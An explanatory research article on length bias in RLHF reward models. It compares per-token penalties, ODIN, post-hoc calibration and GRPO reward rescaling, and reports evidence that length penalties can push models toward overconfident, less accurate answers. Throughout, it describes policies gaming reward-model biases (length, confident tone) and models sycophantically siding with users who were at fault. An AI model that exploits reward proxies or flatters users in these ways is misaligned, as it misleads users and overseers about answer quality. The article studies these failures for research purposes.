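Because tokens are easy to count, a developer can lower the policy's reward for each token it writes, or correct the reward model so that it no longer favours longer answers. None of the fixes that Singhal and colleagues tried in 2023 worked on all three of their datasets. Later methods have done better, and one raised a model judge's scores by more than 15 points while keeping answers at almost their original length. But in a 2026 training run with a token penalty, the answers became shorter, more confident and more often wrong.

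### A fixed price per token

The simplest correction subtracts the same amount for each token:

$$R'(x,y) = R(x,y) - \alpha\,\mathrm{len}(y)$$

Suppose a reward model scores a 100-token answer 1.0 and a 200-token answer 1.5. With a penalty of 0.003 per token, the scores become 0.7 and 0.9, so the longer answer still wins. With a penalty of 0.01, they become 0 and −0.5, and the shorter one wins. The developer has to choose the penalty $\alpha$, which determines how much higher an answer must score to make up for another 100 tokens.

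Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *ODIN* that a penalty of this kind improved the results of PPO training, but they had to tune $\alpha$ by hand. They point out that the relationship between reward and length changes during training as the policy's answers change. A penalty that suits early answers may therefore not suit later ones.

The right length penalty also differs between reward models, because their scores have different scales. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) used eight reward models to rank the 184 chatbots on the AlpacaEval leaderboard, and deducted 0.001 per character from every score. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7b, the deduction hardly changed the ranking. With another, internlm2-7b-reward, it lowered the ranking's correlation with the length-controlled leaderboard from 0.89 to 0.72.

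### Separate heads for length and content

Where an ordinary reward model has one output layer, or head, ODIN has two, both working from the same representation of the answer:

$$R(x,y) = R_{\text{content}}(x,y) + R_{\text{length}}(x,y)$$

During training, ODIN's length and content scores together predict which answer the raters preferred. Extra terms in the objective push the length score to correlate with answer length while reducing the content score's correlation with it. The developers then discard the length head and train the policy on the content score, $R_{\text{content}}$, alone.

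In the earlier example, where raters choose the longer answer 60% of the time, the length head can account for the bonus of 0.41, and the content head can learn from whatever else distinguishes the preferred answers. But if longer answers are better on average, the content head scores them somewhat too low. It can also still reward other features that raters liked, such as a confident tone.

Chen and colleagues trained policies with many settings, plotted each policy's score against its average answer length, and compared the best scores at each length. They did this because the model judge might favour long answers, which would make single scores unreliable. Policies trained with ODIN scored higher than those trained with an ordinary reward model, both with PPO and with a simpler algorithm called ReMax, even though the team had searched more settings for the ordinary reward model, including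 length penalties and caps on the reward. Comparing policies at equal length removes the effect of the judge's length bias, but not of any other bias it shares with the reward model.

### Subtracting the usual reward for an answer's length

Huang and colleagues correct the scores after the reward model has assigned them, without new training or new labels. They assume that each score is the sum of the answer's real quality and a bonus that depends only on its length. To estimate the bonus, they plot the rewards of many answers against their lengths and fit a smooth curve, $\hat R$. When they compare two answers, they subtract the difference that the curve predicts:

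$$\Delta' = \big[R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\big] - \big[\hat R(\mathrm{len}(y_1)) - \hat R(\mathrm{len}(y_2))\big]$$

Suppose a reward model gives answers of about 500 characters an average reward of 1.0 and answers of about 1,500 characters an average of 2.2. If it scores one short answer 1.6 and one long answer 2.4, the long answer leads by 0.8. Subtracting the average reward for each length leaves the short answer with 0.6 and the long answer with 0.2, so the short answer now leads by 0.4.

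The correction relies on the assumption that real quality is, on average, unrelated to length. Suppose that 0.5 of the long answers' usual lead of 1.2 comes from containing more of what users want. The correction should then subtract only 0.7, and the long answer should win by 0.1. Huang and colleagues provide a setting that subtracts only part of the curve, but researchers cannot tell from the rewards alone how large that part should be.

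On the RewardBench benchmark, calibration raised the average accuracy of 33 reward models by 3.1 points, and the per-character penalty raised it by 2.2. The average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02 with calibration, but only to 0.21 with the penalty. Calibrating 300,000 answers took 30 seconds on one ordinary processor.

Huang and colleagues then used the corrected scores for preference training. For each of about 60,000 instructions, they paired the highest-scoring of five answers with the lowest-scoring, then trained on these pairs with DPO. The table shows two of the four combinations of language model and reward model they tried. The win rates are AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rates, and the last row for each model is an average over eight benchmarks with known answers or checkable instructions.

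| | No DPO | Original reward | Length penalty | Calibrated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, win rate | 23.9% | 41.8% | 50.0% | 51.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, average characters | 1,967 | 2,404 | 1,989 | 1,867 |
| Llama 3 8B, eight benchmarks | 62.7 | 60.5 | 61.8 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, win rate | 47.0% | 63.2% | 66.3% | 70.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, average characters | 1,521 | 2,106 | 1,426 | 1,780 |
| Gemma 2 9B, eight benchmarks | 63.7 | 55.3 | 57.3 | 58.3 |

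Every version of the training raised the win rate and lowered the benchmark average. With the calibrated reward, Gemma's win rate rose by more than 23 points while its benchmark average fell by more than 5, so the judge's verdicts were a poor guide to benchmark accuracy. Correcting for length reduced the loss. Across the four combinations, models trained on calibrated rewards scored 0.9 to 3.0 points higher on the benchmarks than those trained on the original rewards.

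### Scaling the reward instead of subtracting from it

A subtractive penalty gives the policy a way to raise its reward without writing better answers. Suppose the penalty is 0.2 for an answer of average length. Halving its length then reduces the penalty by 0.1, whether the reward model had scored the answer 0.9 or 0.1. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, which reported that GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers, also tested subtractive penalties of several sizes. All of them shortened answers rapidly and lowered task rewards.

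The paper proposes Group Relative Reward Rescaling, which multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets longer:

$$R'(x,y_i) = R(x,y_i)\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell_i/\bar\ell}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the length of answer $i$, and $\bar\ell$ is the average length in its group of answers to the same question. With $\alpha = 0.33$, halving an answer of average length raises its reward by about 0.10 if it scored 0.9 before the penalty, but by only 0.01 if it scored 0.1. The policy therefore gains little from shortening bad answers. Comparing each length with the group's average also allows longer answers to questions that need them.

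The team wanted a hypothetical answer of average length with the highest reward in its group to score at least the group's mean after rescaling. They measured how often this held early in training and chose the largest $\alpha$ for which it almost always did, which was 0.33 for maths problems but only 0.00133 for chat.

With an $\alpha$ of 0.00133, an answer twice as long as the average loses about 0.13% of its reward relative to an average one. This small deduction can still matter because of how the team scored chat answers. It subtracted the score of a reference answer from the raw reward model score, then mapped the difference $d$ to a value between 0 and 1 with the function $1/(1+e^{-d})$. Answers that lead the reference by 1 and 2 points get 0.73 and 0.88, a gap that no realistic difference in length could overturn. Answers that lead by 7 and 8 points get 0.9991 and 0.9997, so length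 can decide which one gets the higher reward. The penalty would then mostly affect the ranking of answers that already score well and have nearly equal rewards. This would explain why the answers first grew during training and later became shorter again.

The table gives the scores on two chat benchmarks, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
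|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2 (1,171) | 50.2 (778) |
| Qwen3-8B, standard GRPO | 90.6 (2,343) | 53.5 (1,670) |
| Qwen3-8B, rescaled reward | 92.8 (1,178) | 55.8 (765) |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6 (1,139) | 40.1 (737) |
| Qwen3-4B, standard GRPO | 85.8 (2,374) | 33.9 (1,993) |
| Qwen3-4B, rescaled reward | 85.9 (1,377) | 44.1 (859) |

A model judge scores both benchmarks, and the team did not correct the Arena-Hard-Auto scores for length. A judge with a length bias would have helped the standard GRPO models, whose answers were about twice as long. Such a bias cannot explain why the larger model with the rescaled reward gained 15.6 points, because its answers grew by only 7 tokens. Its 2.2-point lead over standard GRPO is much less certain, since chance could easily produce a gap of that size on a benchmark of about 500 questions.

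Whether standard GRPO appeared to improve the smaller model depended on the benchmark. It raised the model's score by 19.2 points on Arena-Hard-Auto but lowered it by 6.2 points on AlpacaEval, where the model's answers had become nearly three times as long. AlpacaEval's length correction is less reliable for models whose answers are always long, which weakens that result.

The rescaled models may also have learned other traits that both the judge and the reward model score highly, such as a certain tone or format. The paper reports no tests with known answers for its chat models, so its results cannot show whether this happened. It does report such tests for its maths models, whose reward depended on correct answers. On the competition problems of AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 52.4% before training, 57.1% after standard GRPO and 60.1% after training with the rescaled reward.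 Its solutions used 11,079 tokens each after standard GRPO and 7,923 with the rescaled reward. Shortening therefore need not reduce accuracy when the reward checks the answer, but a chat reward model has no answer key to check against.

### Shorter, more confident and less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues tested what else changes when developers penalise length. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with GRPO and the reward

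$$R'(x,y) = R(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{100}$$

In this formula $\lambda$ is the length penalty per 100 tokens, not the strength of the KL penalty. The team trained with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each value. The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2, which also scored the chat answers in the rescaling experiment.

| | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
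| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence that the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence against correctness | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

AUROC is the probability that the model's stated confidence is higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, AUROC would be 0.5. The fall from 0.72 to 0.65 means that the model's confidence became a less reliable guide to whether its answer was correct.

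Accuracy on TriviaQA, which asks factual questions that the model has to answer in its own words, fell by 15 percentage points, although the answers had become only 17% shorter. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not change. The model probably still had the knowledge but did worse when it had to produce an answer instead of choosing one. Five of the eight benchmarks that Huang and colleagues averaged, including MMLU, are multiple-choice tests, so their average could have hidden a similar problem.

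Training without the length penalty left confidence, AUROC and TriviaQA accuracy at the starting model's level, so the penalty, rather than preference training in general, likely caused the changes.

Lamparth and colleagues see this as one bias replacing another. They note that image classifiers can likewise rely more on one misleading cue after researchers suppress another. The length penalty discourages hedging because phrases such as "I am not certain, but" take up tokens. Dropping those phrases also makes an answer sound more confident, and reward models tend to score confident answers highly.

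The experiment does not separate these two incentives. Because caveats add length, the penalty alone could have raised the stated confidence, even if the reward model did not score confident answers higher. Repeating the run with a reward model that doesn't score them higher would show whether the second incentive matters. The fall in accuracy may have a separate cause, since a model that writes less has fewer tokens in which to work out a fact before it answers. To test this, the team could ask the model trained without a penalty to write answers of about 170 tokens and see whether its accuracy also falls.

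Whatever the mechanism, a developer who checked only answer length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success. The run used one small model, one reward model and one kind of penalty, so it is uncertain how often this would happen elsewhere. The rescaling experiment used larger models and a gentler method, but its chat results don't cover stated confidence or factual accuracy, so they neither support nor contradict the finding.

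### Why a fixed set of answers cannot reveal the shift

The theorem of Lamparth and colleagues about fixed test answers, mentioned earlier, holds because the trained policy goes on to write new answers.

An example in the simplified setting of their proof shows how this works. Suppose that a reward model adds up three features of an answer, its length, confidence and accuracy, each measured in standard deviations and with a weight of 1. Users care only about accuracy. A correction removes the length term and leaves the other two alone. When the policy trains on the corrected reward instead of the original one, the average of any feature $j$ changes by

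$$\Delta_j = -\frac{a}{\beta}\,\mathrm{cov}(\text{length}, j)$$

Here $a$ is the weight that length used to have, and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. The covariance measures how feature $j$ varies with length in the starting model's answers. When $a$ and $\beta$ both equal 1, the formula gives the correlation. The table applies the formula to four starting models.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Result |
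|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | The bias is gone |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Accuracy improves, but confidence rises too |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | The bias has moved to confidence |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | The correction did harm |

In the third row, the starting model's long answers are less confident than its short ones, so rewarding length indirectly held confidence down. Without the length term, nothing offsets the reward for confidence, and the policy becomes more confident.

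Average length falls by one standard deviation in all four rows. The reward model, the correction and the fixed test answers are also identical, so every score computed from those answers is the same. Adding perfect quality ratings to the test set would not help, because they would rate the answers in the set, not the ones the trained policy later writes.

The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not that they are common. A developer could also get some warning by collecting the test answers from the starting model, which would reveal the correlations in the table before training. Standard benchmarks for reward models mostly contain answers from other models, and they can mislead in practice too. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy under PPO.

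A second theorem shows that developers can tell the four results apart by comparing answers from policies trained with and without the correction. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the team defines each result by the changes in quality and in other features. The comparison is hard in practice because it requires a trustworthy measure of quality and a complete list of the features that might change.

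AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena evaluate the trained model's own answers, so the first theorem does not apply to them. But they do not report how confidence or flattery changed, so a developer cannot tell from their scores alone whether an improvement came with a new bias.

### Short answers and siding with the user

Flattery may also vary with length. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged every poster to be at fault. A model judge labelled whether each answer endorsed the poster anyway.

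Answers that sided with the poster were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjustment for the model and the post (95% confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0), probably because telling people they were wrong takes more explanation than agreeing with them. A length penalty could therefore favour agreement.

The evidence for that last step is weak. When the team asked the models separately for a plain verdict on who was at fault, length was not reliably linked to siding with the poster. In the training run, the team measured sycophancy by how often the model flipped its answers, and the penalty did not significantly change that rate. The forum result also depends on labels from a model judge, which might be more likely to read a short, friendly answer as an endorsement.

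### Published corrections under best-of-n selection

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested the calibration method of Huang and colleagues and the length-direction method of Fein and colleagues on five reward models, using best-of-n selection.

Calibration nearly eliminated the correlation between reward and length across pooled answers, but not among answers to the same question. After calibration, all four newer reward models tended to score shorter answers higher on AlpacaEval's general instructions, and for three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one. On school maths problems, all five reward models tended to score longer answers higher.

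One explanation is that the pooled curve mixes differences between answers to the same question with differences between questions. Suppose the reward rises by 1.0 per 1,000 characters across all questions, partly because questions that call for long answers tend to get high rewards. Among answers to the same question, it rises by only 0.4. Subtracting the pooled trend turns that 0.4 into −0.6, so the corrected reward model favours short answers. In maths, hard problems may lead to long answers with low rewards. The pooled trend is then too low, and subtracting it leaves a preference for long answers.

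Calibration lowered the length-controlled win rate of the selected answers in two cases and raised it in two others. In one case, their accuracy on the maths problems fell by 3.6 points. All of these cases would have looked like successes if judged by the correlation across pooled answers.

The survey of 30 published studies found the same gap in reporting. In five, the resulting answers got worse in at least one setting, although for Huang's method and Fein's this showed only in the re-test. Another 12 measured an improvement in the answers after training or selection, but did not report enough about other biases to show that none had grown. The remaining 13 did not measure the quality of the resulting answers. No study measured how confident those answers were. Lamparth and colleagues judged the studies by a standard they had just proposed, so a correction may work even if the study describing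 it falls short of that standard.

### What a developer could check

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward model by using it to select answers or in a short training run. Developers should then report whether the resulting answers were correct and how their length, confidence and sycophancy changed. Because the result can depend on the starting model, they should repeat the test with at least two from different families.

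They should also report whether the correction made the rewards larger or smaller overall. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the policy as halving the KL penalty, but a test that counts only correct rankings would miss it because the rankings don't change. In the earlier toy case with two exercise answers, doubling the reward gap would raise the share of long answers from 60% to 69%. GRPO is less sensitive to the scale of the rewards because it divides them by their spread within each group.

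Even together, these checks can only rule out a shift towards features that someone has measured. They would still have revealed the small Llama model's loss of accuracy, and they would be easy to apply to the rescaled Qwen3 models. The team could test the original, standard GRPO and rescaled GRPO versions on TriviaQA and compare their accuracy and stated confidence.
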